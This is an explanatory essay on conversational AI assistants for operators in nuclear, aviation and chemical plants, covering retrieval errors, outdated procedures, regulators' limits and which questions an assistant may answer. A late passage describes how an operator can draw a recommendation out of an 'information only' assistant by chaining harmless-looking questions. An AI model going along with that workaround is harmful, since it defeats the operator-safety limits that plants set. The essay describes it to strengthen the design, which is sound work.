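# Conversational AI assistants for operators in safety-critical work: how far they can support human decisions

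## What a conversational assistant does for an operator

A conversational assistant for operators is an AI system that answers questions and follow-up questions about a hazardous process in ordinary language, typed or spoken. The operator is the person who runs or supervises that process and decides what to do, such as a reactor operator, pilot, air traffic controller or clinician. The assistant draws its answers from manuals, past records and, in some designs, live readings. It can find a document, report a reading, explain a condition, recommend an action or carry one out. In most current systems, the operator still makes the decision after seeing the assistant's answer.

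### The operator's work

Work is safety-critical when a failure or mistake can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Such work leaves little room for trial and error. A clinician cannot take back a drug after injecting it into a vein, and a reactor operator who stops the wrong pump may have only minutes to correct the mistake.

Most of a shift is routine. The operator compares readings with their expected values, keeps the log, tests equipment, starts and stops machines according to written procedures, and briefs the next crew at handover. In abnormal conditions, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, identify the problem, find the procedure that applies, act on it, and watch whether the process responds as it should, often with partial information and under time pressure.

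Procedures do not cover everything that can happen. In *Complex decision-making* (2020), NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore safety regulator, says that field staff often have to diagnose complex, changing and underspecified conditions, and that they look for a response that is good enough rather than the best one. It holds that following prescriptive procedures is not an effective way to manage the risk in such situations. An assistant that draws its answers from procedures is most useful where a procedure exists and fits the case. Where none fits, a search will still return the nearest text, which may be about a different problem.

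### A pump trips on the night shift

In an invented example, a plant cools its equipment with water from two pumps, one running and one on standby. At three in the morning the running pump trips, meaning a protective device shuts it off. An alarm sounds, the equipment starts to warm up, and the operator types a message asking the assistant whether they may start the standby pump.

The approved procedure, revision 5, permits starting the standby pump only after the operator has confirmed that the tripped pump's discharge valve is shut. If that valve is open, the standby pump can push water backwards through the tripped pump, and too little reaches the equipment. A copy of revision 4, which lacks this condition, is still in the plant's document store.

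A large language model (LLM) generates the wording of the reply. It is trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it, and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction. This process does not check the answer against the plant, so the model can produce a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or has no support in its sources. Ndum, a researcher quoted in Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026), reports that general-purpose models tend to hallucinate when users press them for specialist details such as thermal-hydraulic safety margins, and would prefer a tool that replies that it cannot do something. Giving no answer instead of guessing is called abstention.

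Retrieval is the usual remedy. Before the model writes anything, a search component looks for relevant passages in a set of approved documents and puts them in front of the model together with the question. In a common design, a second model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, such that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. It does the same with the question. The software then scores every passage by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

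similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|),

where q is the vector of the question and p that of the passage. The passages with the highest scores go to the LLM, which writes the answer from them and, in well-made systems, attaches the source. RADIANT-LLM, the Texas A&M tool, gives the document's name and the page number.

The score measures similarity in meaning, not whether a document is still in force. Revisions 4 and 5 of the pump procedure differ by one sentence, so their vectors are nearly identical, and either revision may rank first unless the designers add a separate validity check.

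Between the operator's question and the start of the pump there are five steps, and an error can enter at each of them.

| Step | In the pump example | Errors that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The operator asks whether the standby pump may be started | The operator names the wrong pump, leaves out a fact that matters, or does not ask |
| Retrieval | The software searches for passages on starting the pump | It returns revision 4, or misses the right passage |
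| Answer | The LLM writes a reply from the passages | The reply omits the valve condition, or contains one that no document supports |
| Decision | The operator decides whether to start the pump | The operator accepts a wrong answer, rejects a right one, or reads past the condition |
| Action | The operator confirms the valve position and starts the pump | The valve indicator is faulty, the operator starts the wrong pump, or conditions have changed since the answer |

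Relying on an outdated revision is in some ways a worse fault than hallucination. If the model invents a condition, an operator who opens the cited page will not find it there. But if the model accurately reports revision 4, the operator will find a real plant document that permits the start, just as the assistant said. Only the revision number reveals the error, and only to someone who knows the current one. Independent verification, which means checking the answer against a source that does not depend on the assistant, would catch the error reliably. That source could be the controlled paper copy in the control room or a colleague who remembers the valve condition.

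### Information on request and alerts that come unasked

In the pump example, the alarm alerted the operator that something had happened. The assistant could not do this, because a conversational assistant in its basic form produces nothing until someone asks it a question. Control rooms, cockpits and intensive-care wards contain many devices that provide information without being asked, such as alarms that sound when a reading crosses a limit and displays that show trends.

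Now suppose the running pump does not trip. Its impeller is wearing out, and the flow falls slowly over several nights without crossing an alarm limit. An assistant with access to the flow records could answer a question about the trend within seconds, but the operator has no particular reason to ask. An assistant that works only on request helps an operator who already knows there is something to ask about, but in slow or masked failures the operator does not know this.

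Engineers can build tools that report problems without being asked. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that combines a diagnostic program, PRO-AID, with an LLM. PRO-AID monitors the plant in real time and finds faults without waiting for an operator to ask, and the LLM explains the diagnosis in plain language. As with alarms, each unrequested message draws attention away from something else, and a false one does so for no benefit.

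The difference also bears on a common argument for the safety of search tools. Trey Lauderdale heads Atomic Canyon, a Californian company that supplies AI to nuclear plants. In The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), he argued that AI document search is not risky because a worker whose search fails can go back to the old way of looking. This holds only when the worker can see that the search failed. An operator who gets an answer that looks complete but rests on revision 4 has no cue to look further. The argument also doesn't cover questions that nobody asked. The Markup noted that the tool's summaries could be wrong but the underlying documents would stay unaltered, which is a protection as long as people keep opening the documents.

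### The assistants in US nuclear plants

Nuclear power, a cautious industry, already uses such assistants widely. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon released the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to the US fleet after a six-month pilot, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). The company worked on it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets performance standards for plants; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI); and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. NIVA's models were trained on public records of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* reports that it combines these records with proprietary material such as operating records and corrective procedures for equipment.

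NIVA launched with two assistants. The Knowledge Assistant uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The Operating Experience Assistant searches accounts of past plant events by meaning as well as by keyword, and users can ask follow-up questions about the results. Answers include inline citations, which Nuclear Engineering International says plant staff can use to check the answers.

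Neither assistant is well suited to questions about the standby pump's start condition, which depends on the plant's own approved procedure. The Knowledge Assistant covers documents shared across the industry, so it could explain why reverse flow through a stopped pump is a problem. The Operating Experience Assistant could find similar trips at other plants. The operator would need a tool inside the plant to look up the start condition. Atomic Canyon sells one, Neutron, which connects to a station's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. Its first customer was Diablo Canyon in California, where the utility's vice president Maureen Zawalick told The Markup that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures.

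Published claims about the accuracy of these tools need some care. Nuclear Engineering International writes that field-testing at Diablo Canyon proved that Atomic Canyon's FERMI models could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors or hallucinations, but it gives no error rate. FERMI is also the retrieval engine, and a later step writes the answer. ORNL, which helped train the models, describes their purpose in *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* as faster document search and analysis. Better search removes one cause of wrong answers, but the writing step can still fail by itself. When Robert Austin of EPRI showed the system to the regulator's AI symposium in March, his slides carried a note that every screenshot showed unverified output.

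A third assistant, for troubleshooting, was still in development at the August launch, with a pilot planned for later in the year. It was running behind the other two, since Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, had scheduled it for the second quarter. Austin describes its purpose as producing AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it is expected to suggest likely points of failure and take plant operators through mechanical problems step by step, again with citations. Asked about the tripped pump, such a tool would offer a cause and a course of action, not just a page reference.

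The company nevertheless opposes letting AI make decisions. In 2025 Lauderdale told The Markup that he did not want AI running a nuclear plant "right now", and Zawalick called the Diablo Canyon tool a copilot and said it was not a decision-maker. By October 2026 Lauderdale had ruled out AI decisions about plant operations in both the short and long term, citing regulation and risk, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The tool can still shape the decisions operators make. Austin's slides list decision support among the project's objectives, and an operator who follows a suggested plan step by step has made a decision that largely came from the tool.

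Not everyone in the field accepts the line. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reported that speakers at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium described AI that designs, builds and even runs nuclear plants. Tamara Kneese of the research organisation Data & Society said in The Markup that narrow document search can be useful, but doubted that a plant that adopted it would stop there.

*IEEE Spectrum* reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer to integrate AI into their operations during the year and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the passage, along with the magazine's remark that the language models from Atomic Canyon and its competitor Nuclearn "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". The two statements are consistent if "operations" means the work of running a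 plant in the first and control of the reactor in the second. Much of the work of running a plant is paperwork, including records of compliance and of the response to every fault, down to a crack in the pavement. The count of reactors also covers products from several suppliers, and it measures acceptance of an offer, not how often operators on shift ask an assistant questions.

The American Nuclear Society's *AI at work* reports that Southern Nuclear, a utility that built its own assistants on Microsoft's Copilot, uses one to find operating experience when staff prepare maintenance work or troubleshoot equipment, and another to supply references for safety walkdowns. In Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development*, Nuclearn co-founder Jerrold Vincent says nobody can simply hand a nuclear engineer an answer and expect a signature, because the engineer has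 to be able to review the reasoning and adjust it. The established use is therefore document search for people who have time to check the results. An operator asking about a pump at three in the morning is a harder case, because they have less time and more depends on the answer.

### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why checking may be harder than it sounds. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator is left with an arbitrary mix of other tasks, which tends to include the difficult ones. The operator's work always includes checking that the automatic system works properly and taking over when it does not.

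Bainbridge argued that people are bad at both monitoring an automated plant and taking over from the automation. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, and knowledge of the process, which people recall quickly only if they use it often. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the state of the plant, which someone who has only been monitoring may not have. Because operators take over when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than they would for normal running. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they learned when they ran it by hand, but later operators don't have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a human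 to step in, may require the largest investment in training.

Havtil, the Norwegian authority for offshore safety, warns in *Technical solutions for human monitoring and control in automated drilling operations* that errors and bad sensor data can become harder to detect as automated systems take over decisions. It also warns that serious incidents can follow if operators do not see what the system is doing and when they have to intervene.

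A conversational assistant automates searching and remembering, which Bainbridge did not consider. The operator still has to frame a question and read the reply, which is more active than watching a dial, so the loss of skill may well be smaller. But an operator who looks up start conditions by hand also learns where the procedure puts them and what they are for. One who always asks the assistant gets less of this practice, and needs it when the assistant abstains or answers from revision 4. The nuclear industry is particularly exposed to this loss of skill. Part of its case for these tools is that its skilled workforce is shrinking fast, and NIVA's first listed use is transferring knowledge to newcomers. These newcomers stand to gain the most from the answers but are the least likely to notice when one omits the valve condition.

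## Deciding which questions the assistant may answer

The plant has to decide which questions an assistant may answer before anyone builds it. Some wrong answers delay the operator by a minute, while others can lead to wrecked equipment or injury. The difference depends largely on how far the answer replaces the operator's judgement.

### Five kinds of help

The five kinds of help run from finding a document to carrying out an action. In the pump example, each leaves fewer chances to catch an error than the one before.

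Suppose the operator asks only for the procedure, and the assistant returns revision 4, which is out of date. The operator still has to open the document, read its conditions and compare them with the state of the plant, and may notice the old revision number while doing so.

If the operator asks for a reading, the assistant may look up the other pump's discharge valve and report that the tripped pump's valve is shut. The operator then marks the one condition that matters as met. A glance at the control-room panel would expose the mistake, but the operator no longer has an obvious reason to look.

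Explanations are harder to check. The assistant might report that the pump's motor overloaded when the real cause was low pressure in the inlet pipe that the pump shares with the standby pump. The operator would then have a bad reason to start the standby pump, which would soon trip too, even if every reading on the screen was correct. In *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, Fu and Gabriel (2026) describe an assistant that the equipment maker GE Vernova installed at two gas power plants. They warn that naming the wrong cause can mislead the response to an incident. A wrong cause also affects which instruments the operator looks at next.

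The recommendation "start the standby pump" includes a diagnosis, a reading of the procedure and a claim that the procedure's conditions are met. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating the advice that LLMs give in industry, proposes that evaluators judge the action separately from the diagnosis, testing the action against the available evidence, the physical state of the plant and the authority of the person who would act. For example, the standby pump may be the right remedy for the trip, but starting it could still be wrong while the valve is open.

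In the last case, the software sends the start command itself. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of LLM agents in chemical plants, describes systems that turn a recovery plan into the commands an operator would normally give. If the plan leaves out the valve condition, water may start flowing backwards before the operator has finished reading it.

At each step in this order, the assistant has already made a larger share of the decision. The potential harm does not always increase too, because a wrong answer about a valve's position can do as much harm as a wrong recommendation if the operator acts on it without checking.

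### Sorting the questions

The people who sort the questions should include operators and whoever maintains the procedures. They can collect real questions from shift logs, handovers and trial sessions, group them into types, and ask three questions about each type.

The first concerns the worst credible result if the operator acts on a wrong answer. The second is whether the operator can verify the answer independently. The third is whether there is time to do so, and here a rough sum helps:

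time to get the reply + time to check it + time to act < time until harm

Suppose the equipment overheats ten minutes after the pump trips. The assistant's reply takes half a minute, a colleague needs four minutes to walk to the valve and report back, and starting the pump takes one minute. The total is five and a half minutes, so there is time for the check. If the equipment overheated after five minutes, there would not be, and an assistant that depends on the check for safety would lose that safeguard. The estimate should use the times expected on a difficult night shift, with one colleague already busy elsewhere.

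If a wrong answer would do little harm, the ruling can be "answer", and the assistant replies in its own words with citations. If a wrong answer could do serious harm but can be checked in the time available, the ruling is "answer with source only". The assistant then shows the approved passage with its revision number, or the instrument reading with its tag and time, and adds no summary or conclusion. If a wrong answer could do serious harm and can't be checked in time, the assistant should "refuse and refer" by declining to answer and naming the procedure or person to consult.

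| Question and kind of help | If the answer is wrong | Independent check | Time to check | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What did other plants find after similar trips?" (finding a document, for next week's maintenance) | The planner orders a needless inspection or misses a useful one | The original event reports | Days | Answer |
| "What conditions apply before the standby pump may start?" (finding a document) | The operator starts the pump with the valve open, and cooling is lost | The controlled paper copy | A minute or two | Answer with source only |
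| "Is the discharge valve shut?" (reporting a reading) | As above | The panel, or a colleague at the valve | Seconds for the panel, minutes for the valve | Answer with source only |
| "Why did the pump trip?" (explaining, while the equipment warms up) | The standby pump meets the same fault | Inspection of the pump and inlet | Longer than the equipment can wait | Refuse and refer to the alarm procedure |
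| "Should I start the standby pump now?" (recommending) | Cooling is lost, and the operator believes it is restored | Working through the whole decision again | Rarely enough | Refuse and refer to the start procedure and shift supervisor |
| "Start the standby pump for me." (carrying out) | As above, with no pause before the action | None before the command takes effect | None | Refuse and refer to the pump controls |

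Whether the assistant may answer a question depends on the state of the plant as well as on the wording. Answering "Why did the pump trip?" is dangerous while the equipment is warming up but useful the next morning, when an engineer has time to check the answer against the inspection report. The list of rulings therefore has to record the conditions in which each one applies. If the assistant has no way to determine the current conditions, it has to use the stricter ruling throughout.

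In the original example, the operator asked whether they *may* start the standby pump, which could be a request for the rule or for a go-ahead. It is safer for the assistant to treat this as a request for a recommendation, decline to give one, and display the start conditions from revision 5, which still helps the operator. An operator on the night shift can't use a referral to an engineering department that opens at eight, so whoever writes the list should check each referral against the night roster.

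A check can catch some of the assistant's errors and miss others. Comparing its answer with the panel will show if it looked up the wrong valve, because the panel does not depend on the assistant. But the panel and the assistant may both get their reading from the same position sensor. If that sensor is faulty, they will agree and both be wrong, and only the colleague at the valve can catch the error.

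None of the three questions is about how often the assistant is right, because a plant seldom has test results for its own documents at the start, and an average over many easy questions would reveal little about the assistant's accuracy on the one that matters. Later test results can justify a stricter or looser ruling on a question.

A list on paper does not restrain the software, but the design that Fu and Gabriel describe has much of the restraint built in. In an earlier prototype, an LLM planned repeatedly over eight predefined operations for searching a map of the plant's control logic. In the deployed version, fixed software runs these bounded searches. The LLM explains the evidence they return and classifies the user's intent only as a fallback. The connection to the plant is read-only, so no question can start a pump. The system can also decline to answer, and it has a safeguard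 for identifying which equipment the user means. The remaining weak point in sorting questions is the classification itself, because if the software classifies a request for advice as a request for a document, it will apply the wrong rule.

### The cyber agencies' limit on safety decisions

In December 2025, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical processes. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also took part. The agencies wrote that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. Safety here means preventing physical harm to people and property.

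Their main reason is that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself. A hallucination gives the operator false information, which can lead to unsafe operation, damaged equipment or halted production. They add that operators who depend on AI may miss critical information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand. LLMs also make incidents much harder to investigate, because how they reach their outputs is hard to audit and their makers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different replies.

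The agencies use the Purdue Model, a common scheme for grouping a plant's devices and networks into layers, to describe where AI belongs. Level 0 holds the field devices, such as the sensor on the discharge valve. Level 1 holds the local controllers, and level 2 holds the systems operators use to supervise a process, including the control-room displays. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the archive of past readings, where a slow fall in the pump's flow would show. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

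According to the guidance, predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, where they might classify a vibration pattern or forecast when a bearing will wear out. LLMs typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the lower levels. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. An assistant set up this way could hold the pump procedure and a recent copy of the flow readings, but it could not start any equipment. GE Vernova's assistant runs on the plant's own computers because site rules restrict data from leaving, so it probably sits closer to the process than the agencies' typical LLM.

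The guidance as a whole is less strict than its best-known sentence. At level 3, the agencies accept that AI models may give recommendations to support an operator's decisions, but they do not say whether those models may include LLMs. Their limit applies to *making* safety decisions, and an operator who has two minutes to decide and follows a recommendation has formally made the decision alone. But the harm the agencies describe, false information reaching the person who decides, can occur in that case too.

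The guidance's remedy also doesn't suit every case. It calls for people to be involved in critical decisions, and suggests that a plant feed the recommendations of passive AI systems into its existing process for managing changes. That works for a proposal to replace a bearing next month, but not for a decision needed while a pump is down, when no change board meets. The guidance is also voluntary, so a plant that wants to go further has to make its own case. Owners can easily follow its advice to first consider whether an established tool already meets the need. For example, if a gauge in front of the operator shows the water temperature, an assistant that repeats the reading mostly adds a chance of error.

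### EASA's levels and its verification principle

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its approach on the risk and on how much people rely on the system, and does not impose a general ban on LLMs. Its second concept paper on AI, from March 2024, classifies systems by what they do for the user. EASA based this classification on automation research that distinguishes between acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The examples in the right-hand column apply the levels to the pump.

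| Level | Role of the AI system | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without direct contact with the user or a link to a decision | A program sorts flow records overnight |
| 1A | Supports the user in acquiring and analysing information | The assistant finds the procedure, reports the valve position or explains the trip |
| 1B | Supports the user in choosing between actions | It recommends starting the standby pump |
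| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction, and the user can override everything | It starts the pump after the operator agrees |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself under supervision and shares tasks with the user | It and the operator divide the running of the cooling system |
| 3 | Decides and acts with little or no human involvement | It runs the cooling system and alerts a distant supervisor if needed |

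A conversational assistant can never be at level 0, because the operator talks to it directly. A system that carries out an action is at level 2A even if a human made the decision, so adding a button marked "yes, start it" moves the assistant up to 2A. EASA gives the whole system the highest level that any of its functions reaches, and tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. An assistant that usually finds documents but occasionally recommends an action is therefore a 1B system. Refusing to make recommendations can keep an assistant at 1A only if it still refuses when an operator insists.

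EASA rates how bad a failure would be using assurance levels, which are separate from the AI level and set how much evidence a developer must produce. In its 2024 paper, EASA said it would at first accept no machine-learning components at the two highest assurance levels used for aircraft systems, even where the AI only assists. The assurance level corresponds to the first sorting question, and it can rule out even a simple reading if enough depends on that reading.

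The most useful principle for a plant comes from aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may need no qualification if its users fully and independently verify its outputs. Qualifying a tool means showing by agreed evidence that people can depend on it for a stated purpose. If users rely on an output in safety-related work without fully and independently verifying it, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

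Verifying answers fully and independently means checking every reply against a source the assistant didn't choose, so spot-checking one reply in ten or opening the cited page is not enough. The principle favours questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding the right page among thousands may take an hour, but comparing it with the controlled copy takes a minute, so the operator can verify everything and still save time. Verifying the answer to "should I start the pump now?" means making the decision again, so the assistant saves no time. Anyone who reports saving a lot of time on that sort of question has probably stopped checking the answers.

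EASA also writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. The cyber agencies rely more heavily on the human check. In practice, both positions would allow much the same assistant, one that only displays the start conditions. They differ on an assistant that makes recommendations and has strong evidence behind it. EASA's framework offers such an assistant a route to approval, at least where a failure would not be too severe, while the agencies' sentence gives its developer little encouragement.

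That route is still being developed. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed rules on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposed rules cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March, that EASA had yet to respond to them, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to separate parts of aviation. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until August. The proposed issue adds level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

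Standards for qualifying these tools are also unfinished. Slides from a June workshop of ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, listed an international standard with an appendix on qualifying AI tools as a draft. They listed an aviation standard as planned for the end of the year. For now, a plant that decides to qualify its assistant will have to justify much of the method on its own.

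### The cost of withholding advice

Refusing to answer can also hurt people. An operator who gets no answer still has to act, and may act worse without help. In a chemical plant, as *OperAItor* points out, the operator has to act before the process reaches a protective shutdown. An LLM can bring together the alarms, trends, equipment connections and procedures faster than a tired person can. Under the sorting procedure, the assistant withholds its explanation at this point, when it would be most useful. Telling the operator to refer to the procedure doesn't help when no written procedure fits the fault.

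A small calculation shows the force of the argument. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong and *m* the chance that the operator follows wrong advice. Let *r* be the chance that the operator errs despite right advice, and *q* the chance of an error with no advice at all. If all errors cost the same, and operators who reject wrong advice then act correctly, advice reduces errors when

p × m + (1 − p) × r < q.

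In an invented example, an assistant gives wrong advice 5% of the time. Operators follow wrong advice in 80% of cases and err in 2% of cases when the advice is right. Without the assistant, they err in 15% of cases. With it, they err in about 6%, even though they hardly check its advice. A rule that made the assistant refuse to answer would therefore more than double the error rate.

EASA states in its September paper that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, including improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the opening chapters of Issue 03, reports a draft proposal that would let EASA lower the required assurance level by one step if a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. According to the essay, the draft also allows LLMs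 but strictly limits how critical their function may be.

The weakness of this argument is that *p* varies with the type of question. Suppose the assistant is wrong 40% of the time on rare faults that its documents barely cover. With the other figures unchanged, the error rate with advice rises to about 33%, more than twice the unaided rate. If these faults make up a small enough share of questions, the average can still be 5%. The operator cannot tell from the assistant's reply whether the present fault is one of them, and a plant has the fewest test cases for rare faults. The case for going further therefore needs evidence about the particular type of question, in the conditions in which operators will ask it.

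A better way to let the assistant answer questions it would otherwise refuse is to build a check that works in seconds. *OperAItor* discusses several methods for evaluating an action that an LLM proposes. Fixed software can compare the action with the plant's piping diagrams and operating limits. In the pump example, such a program could reject "start the standby pump" whenever the valve indicator showed open, whatever the LLM had written. A second method is to examine how the process would respond to the action. A third is to have another LLM judge the proposal, which needs no process simulator but is less independent, since two language models may miss the same errors.

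If such a check covers the ways the advice could do harm, the answer to the second sorting question changes, and the plant can reconsider the ruling. However, *ADMITBench* states that a favourable verdict covers one proposed action under one version of a plant's encoded rules, and does not establish that the model, the rules or the plant is safe. A checking program that lacks the valve condition will approve the same mistake as revision 4.

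So withholding advice has real drawbacks, which justify work on faster checks and better referrals. But until a plant has those checks, or solid evidence for the type of question being asked, these drawbacks do not justify giving unverified advice on an action the operator cannot undo.

### Whether "information only" is a stable limit

Instead of a table of questions, many suppliers and plants adopt a simpler rule that the assistant gives information and the human decides. Kairós Aeroespacial, which makes a cockpit system called FOR-DEC AI, told its customers that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". According to Ryan, the system helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. But comparing options is part of deciding, and crews are unlikely to choose an option that the software leaves out.

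EASA's 2024 paper classifies a system that arranges information, or even predicts a value, as level 1A. A system that supports a choice between courses of action is level 1B. This includes a system that presents only some of the possible alternatives, so listing two options out of five is decision support even if the list contains no advice.

A single product can also move from giving information to giving advice. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an LLM that receives live data from an experimental rig. It correlated 31 measurements and explained that the rig was producing no power because the control rods were fully inserted, not because of a fault. It asked for more information when the situation was ambiguous, but it also produced a control procedure, with steps of 5%, a 30-second hold after each, and a decision point at 80% rod position.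 It had no external software tools at the time.

Operators can unintentionally get a recommendation from an assistant that is meant to give only information. An operator who isn't allowed to ask "should I start the pump?" can ask whether the valve is shut, then whether the inlet pressure is normal, and then whether anything else prevents a start. If the assistant answers "no" to the last question, it has recommended starting the pump. Each question looks like a request for information, so software that classifies questions one at a time may allow all three. The software has to consider the conversation so far and classify any question that asks for a conclusion about readiness as a request for a recommendation.

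A reply can influence an operator's decision even when everything in it is true and it doesn't tell the operator what to do. For example, the assistant might correctly list the conditions for starting the standby pump but omit last week's note that the pump's bearing was running hot. The operator would see that every condition is met and start a damaged pump.

A plant can't remove this influence, because any reply shorter than the whole archive is a selection. But for the questions that matter most, it can have people make the selection instead of the model. For "answer with source only" questions, the people responsible for the procedure decide in advance that the reply must show the complete list of conditions, in the order of the approved document, and any open defect notes on the equipment. If the software can't retrieve one of these items, it shows that the item is missing. "Information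 only" is then a rule about what a reply contains, which a reviewer can check against a log. It doesn't guarantee that the assistant won't influence the decision.

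## Building answers from approved documents and live data

After a plant decides which questions the assistant may answer, the builders have to supply the material for the answers. Ordinary software does much of this work, from preparing the documents to attaching the sources. Each stage produces its own kind of wrong answer, and many of these errors can be fixed outside the model.

### Preparing the documents

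In the pump example, the assistant could answer from revision 4 because a copy was still in the document store. The surest remedy is to keep superseded documents out of the index, the searchable copy that the software builds from the store. Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues (2025), in *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*, describe a way to do this at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Their assistant is meant for the shift crews of a detector that supplies timing and trigger signals to ALICE, one of CERN's large experiments. Under the proposal, detector experts control which documents enter the collection and give each one a type, subsystem tags and a validity interval. When a new procedure replaces an old one, they remove the old entry or mark it obsolete. The software can then restrict a search at time *t* to passages for which

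valid from ≤ *t* < valid until.

The index is built from a versioned snapshot of the collection, and a log records every change, so an investigator can find out which documents a bad recommendation was based on. But if the plant issues revision 5 at noon and the software doesn't rebuild the index until midnight, the assistant will keep citing revision 4 until then. Rebuilding the index as part of issuing a revision prevents this.

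Converting documents to plain text can also introduce errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Space Operations*, by Schefels, Hartmann and colleagues, reports trials at the German Space Operations Center in August 2023 and January 2024. The second was for the flight control team of Columbus, Europe's laboratory module on the International Space Station. The material used in the two trials included tables, schematics, and notes that mixed German with English and used uncommon abbreviations. When software extracts text from a table, it can lose the link between a number and its heading. The assistant may then give a pressure limit in bar as a limit in psi, or as the limit for a different pump. The operator would still see a precise number with a correct page reference, so someone has to compare the extracted tables with the originals before the assistant goes into use.

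The software also splits each document into passages short enough to search. Suppose one passage ends with "start the standby pump" and the next begins with the condition about the discharge valve. A search may return only the first passage, and the reply will then include the instruction without the condition, even though it matches its source word for word. Splitting the text between procedure steps and keeping each step with its conditions and warnings prevents this.

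### Finding the right passage

The designers have to choose how many passages the search gives the model. In the German trials, the model could not combine information from several documents when it received only one passage, and too many passages slowed the system down and brought in unrelated text. Schefels and colleagues got adequate results with between four and eight. They also had to choose which documents to load. The Columbus team has nearly 400,000 documents, and the trial used 92 manuals, the longest with 8,700 pages. If the answer to a question is in a document that was not loaded, the system can only refuse to answer or guess.

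Similarity search can mix up equipment names just as it mixes up revisions. A question about the start conditions for pump 2A may bring up those for pump 2B. It is safer to filter the documents by equipment tag first, as a database would, and then search by meaning only among the matches.

*Evaluating LLM Adaptation Strategies in Physical Security Operations* (Lindberg and Christiansson, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, measured the effect of this kind of selection in a simulated control room that sends guards to alarms. The guards asked questions by chat, such as where to find the alarm panel in a building. The model's answers averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it received the descriptions of all the buildings, and 0.82 when the software first picked out the description of the building with the alarm. The prompts were otherwise the same. The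 selection also cut the text per question from about 66,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 1,500, and the delay from eight seconds to less than half a second.

The simulation attached every message to an alarm, so the software could always identify the right building. A typed question such as "can I start the pump?" has no such link, so the software has to infer which pump the operator means from the active alarm and show which one it assumed, or ask.

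### Fetching live readings

The procedure states that the discharge valve must be shut, but only a reading shows whether it is. One way to supply readings is to put them into the prompt with every question, as the Texas A&M rig in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* does. Its software labels five bare numbers as primary-loop temperatures, each with its location and unit. The other way is function calling, or tool calling. The model outputs the name of a prepared function and the equipment to apply it to, and ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model.

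Either way, a reading can be stale. If the link to a sensor fails, many systems keep showing the last value, and the assistant may report the valve position from before the trip. The number looks normal and differs from the panel only if the panel has a separate connection. Each reading therefore needs the time of measurement, and the software should withhold it when

time now − time of measurement > permitted age.

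The permitted age of a valve position reading might be a few seconds in the minutes after a trip, whereas an hour's delay may do no harm when an operator is looking at last night's flow trend.

Units and conventions cause similar errors. On the Texas rig, a control rod position of 100% means the rod is fully inserted, which holds the power down. On the Korean reactor simulator described below, rod positions run from 0 to 80, and 80 means fully withdrawn. A model that applies one plant's convention to the other will report the opposite of the truth. The function that fetches the value should convert it and return words such as "fully inserted" along with the number.

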